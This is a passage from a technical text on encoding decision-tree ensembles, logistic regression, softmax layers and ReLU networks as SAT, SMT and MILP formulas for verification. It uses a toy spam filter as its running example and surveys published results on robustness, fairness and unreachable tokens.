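For a single tree, the label predicate is a disjunction of path conditions. Doing the same for an ensemble would mean listing every combination of one leaf per tree, keeping those whose votes or values produce the wanted label, and joining them with "or". T trees with L leaves each have up to L^T combinations.

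The three small trees have 2^3 = 8 combinations of leaves. Two of these are contradictory because they put a message in both the left leaf of tree 1 (at most two links) and the right leaf of tree 3 (more than six). An encoding has to exclude such combinations. Otherwise, the contradictory combination for a new account, which adds up to −0.6 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.5, would suggest that a message with at most two links can be spam, although the table shows that it can't.

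In a larger ensemble, nearly all combinations may be contradictory. The boosted model in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total, which allows up to about 4.5 × 10^137 combinations. But the trees contain only 2,280 tests on four features. These tests cut the input space into the most boxes when they are spread evenly across the features, which gives at most 571 intervals per feature and 571^4, or about 10^11, boxes. Even 10^11 boxes are too many to write out, and the number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

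Auxiliary variables avoid the expansion. Give each tree t a variable r_t for its contribution, and write one implication per leaf:

(x1 ≤ 2.5 ⇒ r1 = −0.6) ∧ (x1 > 2.5 ⇒ r1 = 0.5)

(x2 ≤ 30.5 ⇒ r2 = 0.4) ∧ (x2 > 30.5 ⇒ r2 = −0.3)

(x1 ≤ 6.5 ⇒ r3 = −0.1) ∧ (x1 > 6.5 ⇒ r3 = 0.7)

r1 + r2 + r3 > 0

The conjunction of these lines is the spam predicate. Thirty such trees would need 60 implications and one sum, instead of a list of about a billion leaf combinations. For trees of limited depth, the formula's length is proportional to the total number of leaves. The combinations still exist, but the solver can rule out many of them at once.

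### SMT encodings

An SMT solver can take the formula above with little change. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, encode models from the popular boosting library XGBoost this way, adding a variable for each label's total score. They used the encoding to test explanations from Anchor, a tool that uses samples to estimate which feature values are enough to guarantee a prediction. In one example, Anchor explained the label "reptile" by the animal's lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad also lacks all four, but the model labels it an amphibian. On two of the five datasets, more than 99% of Anchor's explanations had such a counterexample somewhere in the input space.

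VeriGB, a tool that Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) present in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, writes each tree as a disjunction of leaf formulas, each of which also fixes the tree's value. It then joins the trees with "and" and adds the sums. The paper's printed formula for choosing the highest score doesn't restrict the label at all, because it compares each score with itself as well and joins the cases with "or". The robustness check uses a simpler condition. For an input with label c, it runs a separate query for each rival label q, in parallel:

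P(x) ∧ (W(q) > W(c)).

If every query returns "unsat", no rival can score higher than c. But a rival that comes before c in the label order wins a tie, so its query should use "≥".

Before calling the solver, VeriGB deletes every leaf that the permitted changes cannot reach. If the sender of (4, 200) can change one link and wait up to 30 days, each of the three boosted trees has only one leaf left. The sum is then fixed at 0.1, so no search is needed to show that the message stays spam. If the sender can change two links, both leaves of tree 1 can be reached, and cutting the message to two links gets it delivered.

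Einziger and colleagues tested VeriGB on handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by one grey level out of 256 and giving the solver ten minutes per image. With 100 trees, it timed out on 0.5% of images at depth 3, 41.5% at depth 8 and 60% at depth 10. On models that predict house prices, it never timed out with fewer than 500 trees, and it timed out in 16% of cases with 500. Only the six floor-area features could change in that test, so the pruning probably removed many more leaves than it did for the digits.

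### SAT encodings for forests

A SAT encoding of a forest must represent both counts and thresholds with true-or-false variables. The tests at 2.5 and 6.5 links divide the number of links into three intervals, and all values within an interval lead to the same leaves. Izza and colleagues use a variable for each threshold and each interval, and add the same kind of consistency clauses as for a single tree. Each path condition then implies a vote variable, such as "tree 2 votes spam".

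The comparison of votes becomes a cardinality constraint, which requires at least a given number of variables to be true. For n trees, a rival q that comes after c in the order beats it exactly when

(number of trees that vote q) + (number of trees that do not vote c) ≥ n + 1.

If q comes before c, the bound is n, because a tie is enough. For the forest's decision on (4, 200), c is ham and q is spam. One tree votes spam and two don't vote ham, so the total is three, but four is required. The encoder translates such constraints into clauses with a cardinality network, a circuit that in effect sorts the true values to the front, so that the k-th output is true exactly when at least k inputs are.

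When a forest of n trees votes between two labels, it's enough to count one label's votes. The label that loses ties needs ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 votes, and the one that wins them needs n/2 rounded up. Izza and colleagues print ⌊n/2⌋ for the second bound, which is right only when n is even. With three trees, it would let one vote beat two. Their experiments used forests of 100 trees, so the error would not have affected their results.

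For sums with arbitrary leaf values, they use MaxSAT, which looks for the solution with the greatest total weight among those that satisfy all the compulsory clauses. The weights are the leaf values, and the solver maximises W(q) − W(c). If the maximum is negative for every rival q, every input under consideration keeps label c. The solver can often stop before it finds the exact maximum, as soon as it has an upper bound below zero or an input for which the difference is zero or more. The check counts every tie as a possible change of label, so it may reject a valid guarantee but never accepts a false one.

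### The MILP encoding

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find the nearest input with a different label by solving one optimisation problem. Each test gets a 0-or-1 variable p, and each leaf gets a variable l that is 1 if the input reaches it. The leaf variables of a tree sum to 1. At the root, p equals the sum of the leaf variables on the "yes" side. At every other node,

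(sum of l on the "yes" side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of l on the "no" side).

For two-leaf trees, the leaf variables are just p and 1 − p, so we can leave them out. Let p1, p2 and p3 be 1 when x1 ≤ 2.5, x2 ≤ 30.5 and x1 ≤ 6.5. The boosted filter's sum is then

0.9 − 1.1·p1 + 0.7·p2 − 0.8·p3,

with the constraint p1 ≤ p3, since a message with at most 2.5 links also has at most 6.5. For (4, 200), only p3 is 1 and the sum is 0.1. To turn the message into ham, the solver must make the sum zero or less.

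The distance is also linear in these variables. Starting from four links, the smallest change is two links to reach 0–2, none to stay in 3–6 and three to reach 7–20, which is 3 + 2·p1 − 3·p3. Starting from an age of 200 days, it is 170·p2. Dividing by the ranges and adding gives the quantity to minimise:

(3 + 2·p1 − 3·p3)/20 + 170·p2/2,000.

The optimum is p1 = p3 = 1 and p2 = 0, at a distance of 0.1, so the sender should remove two links. MILP does not allow strict inequalities, so for a change from ham to spam an encoder can require the sum to be at least a small positive number.

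Kantchelian and colleagues applied the method to models that tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. The method found optimal changes for a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 and for a forest of 80 much deeper trees. These two were the easiest of the seven models to fool, although each misclassified at most 0.25% of test images. The attack was approximate for the neural network and one other model, so both may be less robust than they appeared. This doesn't affect the finding that the tree ensembles were less robust than the linear models, because the solver handled both kinds of model exactly.

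### Why the problem is NP-hard

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the classifier decision problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles by translating 3-SAT into trees. A 3-SAT formula is a conjunction of clauses with three literals each, such as a ∨ ¬b ∨ c, and deciding whether one is satisfiable is a standard NP-complete problem. Each clause becomes a tree:

```
a?
    yes: +1
    no:  b?
             no:  +1
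             yes: c?
                      yes: +1
                      no:  −m
```

Here m is the number of clauses. Only one path in each tree makes its clause false, and that path ends at −m. If an input satisfies every clause, all the trees return +1 and the sum is m. If it violates any clause, the sum is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. An input with a positive sum therefore exists exactly when the 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, so a fast method for all tree ensembles would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

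The argument also works for votes. Suppose each clause tree votes yes or no, and another m − 1 trees always vote no. Yes then wins only if all m clause trees vote yes. Izza and colleagues use a similar trick with constant trees to prove that checking a minimal explanation of a forest is also hard.

None of these trees has more than four leaves. The difficulty comes from trees that share features, because choosing a leaf in one tree restricts the choices in others. Calzavara and colleagues avoid this difficulty by training a restricted class of ensembles whose robustness a program can verify in polynomial time.

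### Solvers built for trees

General-purpose solvers don't use the fact that every leaf is a box. Chen and colleagues use it to build a graph with a vertex for every leaf and an edge between two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a point, so an input can reach a combination of leaves, one per tree, exactly when every two of those leaves are connected. Their algorithm searches for such combinations in stages and can stop early with a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It was hundreds of times faster than MILP and gave tight bounds for boosted models with hundreds of deep trees.

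*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, which treats a wider range of questions as optimisation problems and returns bounds when it can't finish. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues) uses Veritas to check ensembles that choose actions for robots and in logistics planning. Veritas outperformed both Z3 and the MILP solver Gurobi on all but the smallest problems.

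The version they used accepts only box-shaped limits on the input, so they turn other constraints into extra trees. For example, to enforce the earlier rule of at most one link per 50 days of account age, they would add a tree for every combination of links and age that breaks it. Each tree subtracts a very large number from the target label's score, so no forbidden input can receive that label. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of features in the constraint, so this works only for constraints on a few features.

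### Results from 2026

The lateral-spreading study used data on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face (such as a riverbank), slope and strength of shaking. Its physical requirements were:

- A. If groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the model doesn't predict spreading.
- B. Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
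- C. More than 2.5 km from a free face and with shaking below 0.35 g, the model doesn't predict spreading.
- D. The same as C, but only for nearly flat ground.

A boosted model with 100 trees and 82.5% accuracy broke all four, and Z3 found each counterexample within a second. When retrained so that each of three features could push the risk in only one direction, the model met B but still broke the others, and its accuracy fell to 69.3%. An explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate curves for single features and tables for pairs, met B, C and D at 67.2% accuracy when all four features were restricted in this way. It broke A only narrowly, with a predicted probability of 50.3% at a groundwater depth of 5.003 m.

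Requirement B compares two inputs, so the direct formula contains two copies of the ensemble. Z3 took 480 seconds to prove this formula for the retrained model. Checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds in total. These separate checks are enough for a proof, because a sum of functions that never decrease can't decrease either. If one tree fails, the others may still compensate, so the full formula is necessary.

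None of the study's 33 model variants combined more than 80% accuracy with full compliance. This comparison covered only B and used 120 sampled profiles instead of proofs. Only four sites in the data met the conditions of C, so the models had few examples to learn from there.

Izza and colleagues compared encodings on 31 datasets, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. With forests of 100 trees, the largest SAT formula had 44,523 variables and 88,696 clauses. Finding a minimal set of features that guarantees the label took 2.78 seconds on average for the slowest dataset. Checking whether an input's label could change took at most 2.7 seconds on average.

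In results the group first published in 2022, finding such a set for boosted models with 50 trees per label took an average of 3.2 seconds with MaxSAT and 16.7 seconds with SMT. The longest runs took 42 seconds with MaxSAT and almost 25 minutes with SMT. In the new tests on contrastive explanations, SMT was sometimes faster for small models with two labels, but it often exceeded the five-minute limit on larger ones. MaxSAT's advantage is therefore greatest when there are many labels.

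They also looked for unfair treatment, where two people who differ only in protected features such as race or gender receive different labels. The SAT solver found such pairs for three of four forests and proved that the fourth had none, taking under half a second for each forest. One of the three unfair forests, trained on employment data, had 100% test accuracy.

A single pair makes a forest unfair by this definition, so the result doesn't show how common such pairs are. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives a method for measuring how much of the input space is affected, using the boxes into which the trees divide it.

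### How many trees solvers can handle

The number of trees is a poor guide to difficulty. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019) reports completed SMT runs with 190 to 220 trees, but the search settings had to be adjusted to avoid timeouts. The lateral-spreading study credits Varshney and colleagues with a combined MILP and SMT method that handles 800 trees. MILP had already solved the model with 1,000 trees in 2015.

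Tree depth can matter more. *PINE* (2026) describes a method that removes trees from a boosted model while preserving its predictions on realistic inputs. With 30 trees, the method's average running time rose from 3.82 to 932.75 seconds as the maximum depth increased from 2 to 5.

Kantchelian and colleagues trained a second 1,000-tree model on millions of altered images to make it harder to fool, and increased the tree depth from 4 to 6. The MILP solver was still searching for an optimal attack on this model after a day. Judging by the best attacks found within an hour, it resisted changes to a few pixels much better than the original model but was easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels.

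## Logistic regression, softmax and argmax: comparing scores

A boosted model adds up numbers stored at leaves. Logistic regression instead adds up the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight, so there are no paths to follow. It then turns the sum into a probability with an exponential function, which solvers for linear arithmetic can't handle. If we only want to know which label the model predicts, we can leave the exponential out, and the label predicate is a short list of linear inequalities.

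### Two labels: one linear inequality

With two labels, the model computes a single score z = w·x + w0, where w·x stands for w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … and w0 is a constant. The sigmoid function turns this score into the probability of the positive label:

sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the model outputs the positive label when this probability is at least t, for some threshold t between 0 and 1. The condition simplifies as follows, and every step also works in reverse:

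1/(1 + e^(−z)) ≥ t

1 + e^(−z) ≤ 1/t

e^(−z) ≤ (1 − t)/t

z ≥ ln(t/(1 − t))

For t = 0.5, the right-hand side is ln 1 = 0, so the predicate is w·x + w0 ≥ 0. For t = 0.9, the predicate is w·x + w0 ≥ ln 9, where ln 9 is about 2.197. A stricter threshold shifts the boundary between the labels without tilting it.

A version of the message filter that only chooses between spam and ham uses z = 2·x1 − 3b − 1, where x1 is the number of links and b is the account age in hundreds of days. The message (4, 200) has z = 8 − 6 − 1 = 1, which gives a spam probability of 0.73. The filter blocks it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. At 0.9, the filter blocks a message from a 200-day-old account only if it has at least five links. Five links give z = 3 and a probability of 0.95.

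Conventions differ on which label a score of exactly 0 gets. In scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, the positive label requires a probability greater than 0.5 or a score greater than 0, so a score of 0 gets the negative label. Karimi and colleagues write the output of a two-label network as (y = 1 ∧ z ≥ 0) ∨ (y = 0 ∧ z < 0), so a score of 0 gets the positive label. For the two-label filter, the two rules give different labels to seven of the 42,021 possible inputs, including (2, 100).

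A wrong threshold is a far more serious error than a wrong tie rule. In a scikit-learn example, tuning a model for an insurance company's costs moved the threshold from 0.5 to around 0.02. For a sigmoid output, that moves the boundary from z = 0 to about z = −3.89. An encoder that reads only the weights would miss this change, because the threshold isn't one of the weights.

### Three or more labels: softmax preserves order

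With K labels, each label c has its own weights and therefore its own score S(c). Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(c) = e^S(c) / (e^S(1) + e^S(2) + … + e^S(K)).

The denominator is positive and the same for every label, so p(c) ≥ p(j) exactly when e^S(c) ≥ e^S(j). The exponential function always increases, so this holds exactly when S(c) ≥ S(j). Softmax therefore leaves the labels in the same order, and argmax picks the same winner before and after it. Label c has the highest probability, possibly tied, exactly when

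S(c) ≥ S(j) for every other label j.

Each comparison is linear in the features because the difference between two weighted sums is another weighted sum, so the predicate for one label is a conjunction of K − 1 linear inequalities.

Suppose training gives the three-label filter the scores

S(ham) = −x1 + 2b + 1

S(review) = 1.5

S(spam) = x1 − b.

For the message (4, 200), b = 2 and the calculation is:

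| Label | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ham | 1 | 2.72 | 0.19 |
| review | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| spam | 2 | 7.39 | 0.51 |

The filter blocks the message, and we could have stopped at the scores. If the earliest label in the order ham, review, spam wins ties, as in the forest example, the predicates simplify to

φ(x, ham) = (x1 − 2b ≤ −0.5) ∧ (2·x1 − 3b ≤ 1)

φ(x, review) = (x1 − 2b > −0.5) ∧ (x1 − b ≤ 1.5)

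φ(x, spam) = (x1 − b > 1.5) ∧ (2·x1 − 3b > 1).

Review wins on only 200 of the 42,021 inputs, all of them messages with at most three links from accounts younger than 175 days.

Some multiclass models don't use softmax. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* describes a one-versus-rest option that applies a sigmoid to each score and divides each result by their sum. The sigmoid is also an increasing function, so the same predicates work. The library has deprecated this option, but older models may still use it.

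The argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also covers a neural network whose last step is softmax. PySCIPOpt-ML's *Mixed Integer Formulations*, the documentation of a package that writes trained models as constraints for the solver SCIP, leaves out the final activation of a classifier for this reason. A softmax in the middle of a network, as in the attention layers of language models, can't be left out, because later layers use its actual values, not just their order.

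### Ties and strict inequalities

Two labels share the top score on 12 of the filter's inputs. At (5, 300), for example, ham and spam both score 2. The order above delivers this message, while the reverse order would block it. NumPy's argmax returns the first of several equal maxima. The documentation for MindSpore, a machine-learning framework, warns that its argmax may not return the first on Ascend chips. So the tie rule can depend on the hardware, and rounding in the scores can create additional ties.

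If the tie rule is unknown, a verifier can treat every tie as a possible change of label, as the MaxSAT check for boosted trees does.

SMT solvers typically handle linear arithmetic with exact fractions and accept strict inequalities directly. Solvers for linear programming and MILP usually work with rounded numbers and treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than some tolerance. PySCIPOpt-ML gives SCIP's default as 10^−6. Its encoding for three or more labels uses a variable m and a slack variable s(c) ≥ 0 for each label, with

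S(c) + s(c) + m = 0.

Exactly one label gets the output value 1, and that label's slack must be zero. For the scores 1, 1.5 and 2, this forces m = −2 and slacks of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the solver has to choose spam. If ham scored 1.9999999 instead of 1, its slack would be below the tolerance and the solver could choose ham. The documentation also prints the two-label rule with its inequalities reversed, so copying it would select the label with the lower score.

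As with trees, we can replace the strict inequality S(c) > S(j) with S(c) ≥ S(j) + ε, where ε is larger than the tolerance. This excludes inputs where S(c) exceeds S(j) by less than ε, so a result of "no solution" no longer covers them. If the features are whole numbers and the weights are short decimals, we can choose ε so that no inputs are excluded. For example, every difference between two of the filter's scores is a multiple of 0.01, so ε = 0.01 excludes nothing. The strict test x1 − b > 1.5 can then be written in whole numbers as 100·x1 − x2 ≥ 151.

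### When the probability itself matters

A mail service might block a message only if the spam probability is at least 0.9 and hold everything less certain. The order of the scores is not enough to check this. The condition p(c) ≥ τ says that e^S(c) is at least τ times the sum of all the exponentials. Dividing by e^S(c) and rearranging gives

(sum over every rival j of e^(S(j) − S(c))) ≤ (1 − τ)/τ.

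With two labels there is only one exponential, and taking logarithms gives the earlier linear inequality. With three or more, the logarithm of the sum doesn't split into separate terms, so the condition has to keep the softmax.

The inputs that satisfy the condition still form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside. Each exponent is linear in the features and the exponential function is convex, so the sum is convex as well, and the inputs where a convex function stays below a constant always form a convex region. But the region is not polyhedral, which means that no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly. For three labels, let u and v be the two rivals' scores minus the score of c, and let R = (1 − τ)/τ. The boundary is the curve

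v = ln(R − e^u),

which bends everywhere, whereas a finite list of linear inequalities always produces straight edges. Further labels add more exponentials, and the boundary stays curved. (The exception is a model whose score differences can't vary independently. With a single feature, for instance, the region is just an interval.)

Linear inequalities can still bracket the region. Every term in the sum is positive, so none can exceed R on its own. This gives a necessary condition for each rival j:

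S(c) − S(j) ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

In the other direction, if each of the K − 1 terms is at most R/(K − 1), the sum is at most R. This gives a sufficient condition:

S(c) − S(j) ≥ ln((K − 1)·τ/(1 − τ)) for every rival j.

For three labels and τ = 0.9, the bounds are ln 9 = 2.197 and ln 18 = 2.890. Here is how they sort four messages:

| Message | Spam's lead over ham | Spam's lead over review | What the bounds show | Spam probability |
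|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| (5, 200) | 3.0 | 1.5 | below 0.9 | 0.786 |
| (6, 200) | 5.0 | 2.5 | undecided | 0.918 |
| (8, 420) | 2.4 | 2.3 | undecided | 0.840 |
| (7, 200) | 7.0 | 3.5 | at least 0.9 | 0.970 |

The bounds are ln(K − 1) apart for any τ. This gap is about 0.69 for three labels, but about 11.8 for a language model that chooses among 128,000 possible next pieces of text, and in that case the bounds may leave many inputs undecided.

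A linear solver can narrow the gap step by step. It searches with the necessary conditions and finds a candidate, say (8, 420), whose true probability is too low. Because the sum of exponentials is convex, it never falls below its tangent plane at that point. Requiring the tangent plane to be at most R is therefore a linear constraint that removes (8, 420) but keeps every input that meets the threshold. The solver adds this constraint and searches again.

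Proving that the probability stays above τ is harder, because the counterexamples lie outside the convex region. If the permitted changes form a box, the sum is largest at one of the corners, so checking the corners is enough. Suppose the sender of (7, 200) can change one link and wait up to 30 days. The worst of the four corners is (6, 230), where the spam probability is 0.887, so the message keeps its label but its probability can fall below the 0.9 threshold. Each extra feature doubles the number of corners, so a verifier would first try the sufficient condition, which needs only the smallest lead over each rival.

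### What linear models cost to solve

With real-valued features and linear limits on the input, checking whether any input gets label c is a linear programming problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. Karimi and colleagues note that their formulas contain only linear expressions and call the Fourier–Motzkin algorithm an efficient way to decide them. That algorithm eliminates one variable at a time. A single elimination can turn n inequalities into n²/4, so the algorithm can become impractical when there are many features, while linear programming avoids this growth.

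If the permitted changes form a box, we can check robustness without a solver. As with boosted trees, we can check each rival label separately. Spam's lead over ham is 2·x1 − 3b − 1, which is smallest when the message has the fewest links and the account is the oldest that the limits allow. If the sender of (4, 200) can only wait up to 30 days, the smallest lead is 8 − 6.9 − 1 = 0.1 over ham and 4 − 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.2 over review, so the filter still blocks the message. If the sender can also remove a link, the lead over ham falls to −1.9 and the message gets through.

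The nearest input with another label takes one linear program per label, with no binary search. For ham, the solver minimises δ subject to

−δ ≤ (x1 − 4)/20 ≤ δ

−δ ≤ (x2 − 200)/2,000 ≤ δ

and the two inequalities in φ(x, ham). The optimum is (3.8, 220), at a distance of 0.01. Nobody can send 3.8 links, and the nearest real message is (4, 234), at a distance of 0.017. The sender has to wait 34 days.

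Whole-number features can also change how hard the problem is. Suppose the features are 0 or 1, a is a list of positive whole numbers, t is another whole number, and three labels have the scores

0, a·x − t, and t − a·x.

If the first label wins ties, it wins exactly when neither of the other scores is positive, which means a·x = t. The label is therefore possible exactly when some of the numbers in a add up to t. Deciding whether they do is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. With a = (3, 5, 9, 14), the label is possible for t = 19, because 5 + 14 = 19, but not for t = 20. If the features could take any value between 0 and 1, a linear program would find a solution for t = 20, such as (1/3, 1, 0, 1). Giving the first label a constant score of 0.5 has the same effect without relying on the tie rule.

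If the numbers are small, subset sum can be solved quickly with a table of all reachable totals, so the hard cases need large or very precise weights. With many labels, however, the problem is hard even when the weights are tiny. The 3-SAT translation used for tree ensembles works here too, with each clause becoming a rival label instead of a tree. For example, the clause a ∨ ¬b ∨ c becomes a label with score b − a − c, which is positive only when the clause is false. If another label has a constant score of 0 and wins ties, some input gets that label exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

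With two labels and no constraints linking the 0-or-1 features, most of the difficulty disappears. To get the highest score, we set every feature with a positive weight to 1 and the rest to 0. To change the label by switching as few features as possible, we start with the switch that moves the score furthest toward the other label, then make the next most effective switch, and so on until the label changes. If switches have different penalties, finding the set with the lowest total penalty that changes the label is a knapsack problem, which is again NP-hard.

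### One inequality or 352,716 conjunctions

A linear inequality can be far shorter than the same condition written as paths. Take 21 yes-or-no features and a model that outputs the positive label when at least 11 of them are true:

x1 + x2 + … + x21 ≥ 11.

Written as a disjunction of conjunctions, this condition needs a separate conjunction for each of the 352,716 ways to choose 11 features out of 21. No shorter list works, because a conjunction that accepted two different inputs with exactly 11 true features each would also accept the input in which only the features true in both are true. That input has at most 10 true features, so the model gives it the negative label.

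Each path condition in a decision tree is a conjunction, so a tree that computes the same rule needs at least 352,716 positive leaves, and by symmetry the same number of negative ones. It is therefore better to encode a linear model for a SAT solver with a counting circuit than by listing the cases. Such a circuit, like the one Izza and colleagues use for votes, uses auxiliary variables to keep the formula short.

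Trees are better at other rules, such as "exactly one of x1 and x2 is true". A tree with four leaves can express this rule, but no single linear inequality can. The two positive inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the same midpoint as the two negative ones, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a line separating the two pairs would need to have that midpoint on both sides, which is impossible. Adding layers that only compute more weighted sums doesn't help, because a network without a nonlinear function in its hidden units is no more expressive than a linear model (Fang and Serra, 2026, *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*).

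### Labels that no input can produce

A linear model can also have labels it never predicts, just as the forest never predicted review. In the three-label filter, the average of the ham and spam scores is 0.5 + b/2, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more. If training had given review a constant score of 0.4 instead of 1.5, the filter would never hold a message, even though review would always have a positive probability.

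The same kind of average explains every such case in a linear model with unrestricted real-valued inputs. A label can't win outright exactly when some weighted average of its rivals' scores has the same feature weights and a constant at least as large. If the model has no constants, this means the label's weight vector lies in the convex hull of its rivals' weight vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them.

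Researchers became interested in this because of language models. A language model is a classifier whose labels are tokens (words or pieces of words). Its output layer computes one linear score per token from a much shorter list of numbers, which the rest of the network supplies. With tens of thousands of tokens and only a few hundred numbers, some weight vectors could easily end up surrounded by others. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) tested whether this happens in published models.

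Their exact test is a linear program that looks for the largest ball of inputs on which a token scores highest. It was too slow to run on whole vocabularies, so they first ran a faster search, which starts with the token's own weight vector as the input. If another token scores higher there, the search reflects the point across the boundary between the two tokens and checks again, for up to 2,500 steps. The token is reachable if the search finds an input where it scores highest. They ran the linear program only on tokens for which the search failed.

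They checked 150 models. None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unreachable token. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, all of them from one collection of 32. The paper gives the number of distinct unreachable tokens as 427 in one place and 476 in another. Of these, 307 were single characters and only two were word stems. They concluded that most practitioners didn't need to worry about unreachable tokens. They tested greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the top token, and left open what happens under beam search, the usual method for translation.

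*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that a short list of numbers doesn't limit which token can score highest, so unreachable tokens aren't inevitable. Two numbers are enough, because we can place any number of weight vectors around a circle, and each gives the highest score when the input points in its direction. Basri and Jacobs (2026) show in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. These results concern what an output layer could do, so we still have to check whether a particular trained layer has unreachable tokens.

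The problem is much worse for models that can give an item several labels at once, each whenever its own score is positive, because entire combinations of labels can be impossible. With three labels, two input numbers and no constants, at most six of the eight combinations are possible, whatever the weights. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, show that the number of impossible combinations grows exponentially with the number of labels. They trained a model with 50 input numbers to assign 8,921 medical codes to hospital records, and found a record in the test data whose seven codes the model could never output together. Their test for impossible combinations has to require a margin of 10^−8, because the solver can't reliably distinguish much smaller values from zero. They also designed an output layer that guarantees that every combination of up to k labels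 is possible if it has at least 2k + 1 input numbers. The records had up to 80 codes each, so covering all of them would take 161 input numbers.

The reassuring result for language models does not always hold for quantised models, whose weights developers have rounded to save memory. In *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, Pappalardo (2026) found that Llama-3.2-1B has no unreachable tokens at full precision, but between 160 and 284 after rounding to 8 bits, depending on the rounding scheme. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 834 unreachable tokens in one 8-bit scheme, including 550 of its 2,550 Thai tokens. Rounding gave many of these tokens exactly the same weights as another token, so they can tie for the highest score but never hold it alone. Pappalardo counts all of them as unreachable. A decoder that picks the earliest of tied tokens could still produce one from each identical group, but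 this would make reachable at most 33 of the 264 tokens counted as unreachable for Llama in one scheme.

Rounding to 8 bits had little practical effect. In 32 million positions of Wikipedia text, an unreachable token was never the correct next one for any of the three models tested. At 3 bits, however, 175 GPT-2 tokens became unreachable, including single digits, and Pappalardo found 52 places where the original model chose the correct digit and the rounded model couldn't. This applies only to greedy decoding, since random sampling can still pick a token that never has the highest score. It also applies only if the output layer is rounded, and several popular formats keep that layer at higher precision.

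All these checks on language models cover only the output layer. If no input to that layer makes a token win, no text will either. But a token that wins for some input may still be unreachable, because the rest of the network might never produce that input. Finding out whether it can would require a formula for the hidden layers as well.

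## ReLU networks: a constraint for every hidden unit

A neural network passes the features through one or more layers of hidden units before computing its scores. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is on when the input to its ReLU is positive and off otherwise. According to Fang and Serra, ReLU became the most widely used function of this kind within a few years of its adoption in deep networks around 2010, and became less dominant only with the architectures behind generative AI.

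The following version of the message filter has two hidden units. As before, b is the account age in hundreds of days:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − b)

h2 = ReLU(b − 1)

S(spam) = 2·h1 − h2

S(ham) = h2 + 1

The hidden unit h1 is positive when the number of links exceeds b, and h2 is positive when the account is more than 100 days old. With b = 2, the message (4, 200) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Spam scores 3 and ham scores 2, so the filter blocks the message. Ham wins ties, as in the earlier examples.

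### Encoding the network layer by layer

The encoding follows the order of the calculation. Each unit gets two auxiliary variables, z for its weighted sum and h for its output. Two more variables, s and m, hold the spam and ham scores:

z1 = x1 − b

z2 = b − 1

(z1 > 0 ∧ h1 = z1) ∨ (z1 ≤ 0 ∧ h1 = 0)

(z2 > 0 ∧ h2 = z2) ∨ (z2 ≤ 0 ∧ h2 = 0)

s = 2·h1 − h2

m = h2 + 1

s > m

The conjunction of these lines is the spam predicate. For ham, the last line becomes s ≤ m. A deeper network needs the same two kinds of line for each additional layer, with the previous layer's h variables in place of the features. We can leave out a final softmax, as with logistic regression.

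The ReLU lines can take other forms. Albarghouthi writes two implications, (z > 0 ⇒ h = z) ∧ (z ≤ 0 ⇒ h = 0), just as a decision tree can be a conjunction of implications instead of a disjunction of leaves. Another exact form is

(h ≥ z) ∧ (h ≥ 0) ∧ (h = z ∨ h = 0).

Without the two inequalities, the constraint would be only "h = z or h = 0", and a solver could set h1 to 0 for the message (4, 200). Spam would then score −1 and ham 2, so the solver would report that the filter delivers a message it actually blocks.

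### Why the extra variables do no harm

The formula has six variables besides the two features, but it stays exact because the features determine all six. Given x1 and b, the equations determine z1 and z2. Exactly one case of each ReLU line then applies, which determines h1 and h2, and these determine the scores. In a deeper network, each layer's values determine the next layer's in the same way. Each input therefore allows exactly one assignment of the auxiliary variables, which consists of the values the network computes.

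This matters when we negate a predicate. Suppose we want all inputs that are *not* spam. If we negate the whole conjunction, the solver can satisfy the formula by violating any line, for example by setting h1 to 7, so every input looks like a solution. We should instead keep the lines that define the network and change only the comparison s > m to s ≤ m. This gives the true negation because each input allows only one set of hidden values.

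A requirement that compares two inputs needs separate auxiliary variables for each copy of the network. If the copies shared h1 and h2, the formula would cover only pairs of inputs that have the same hidden values.

### The four activation patterns

An activation pattern is a choice, for every ReLU unit, of whether it is on or off. Once we fix a pattern, each h is either z or 0, and the scores become linear functions of the features. The filter has two units and therefore four patterns:

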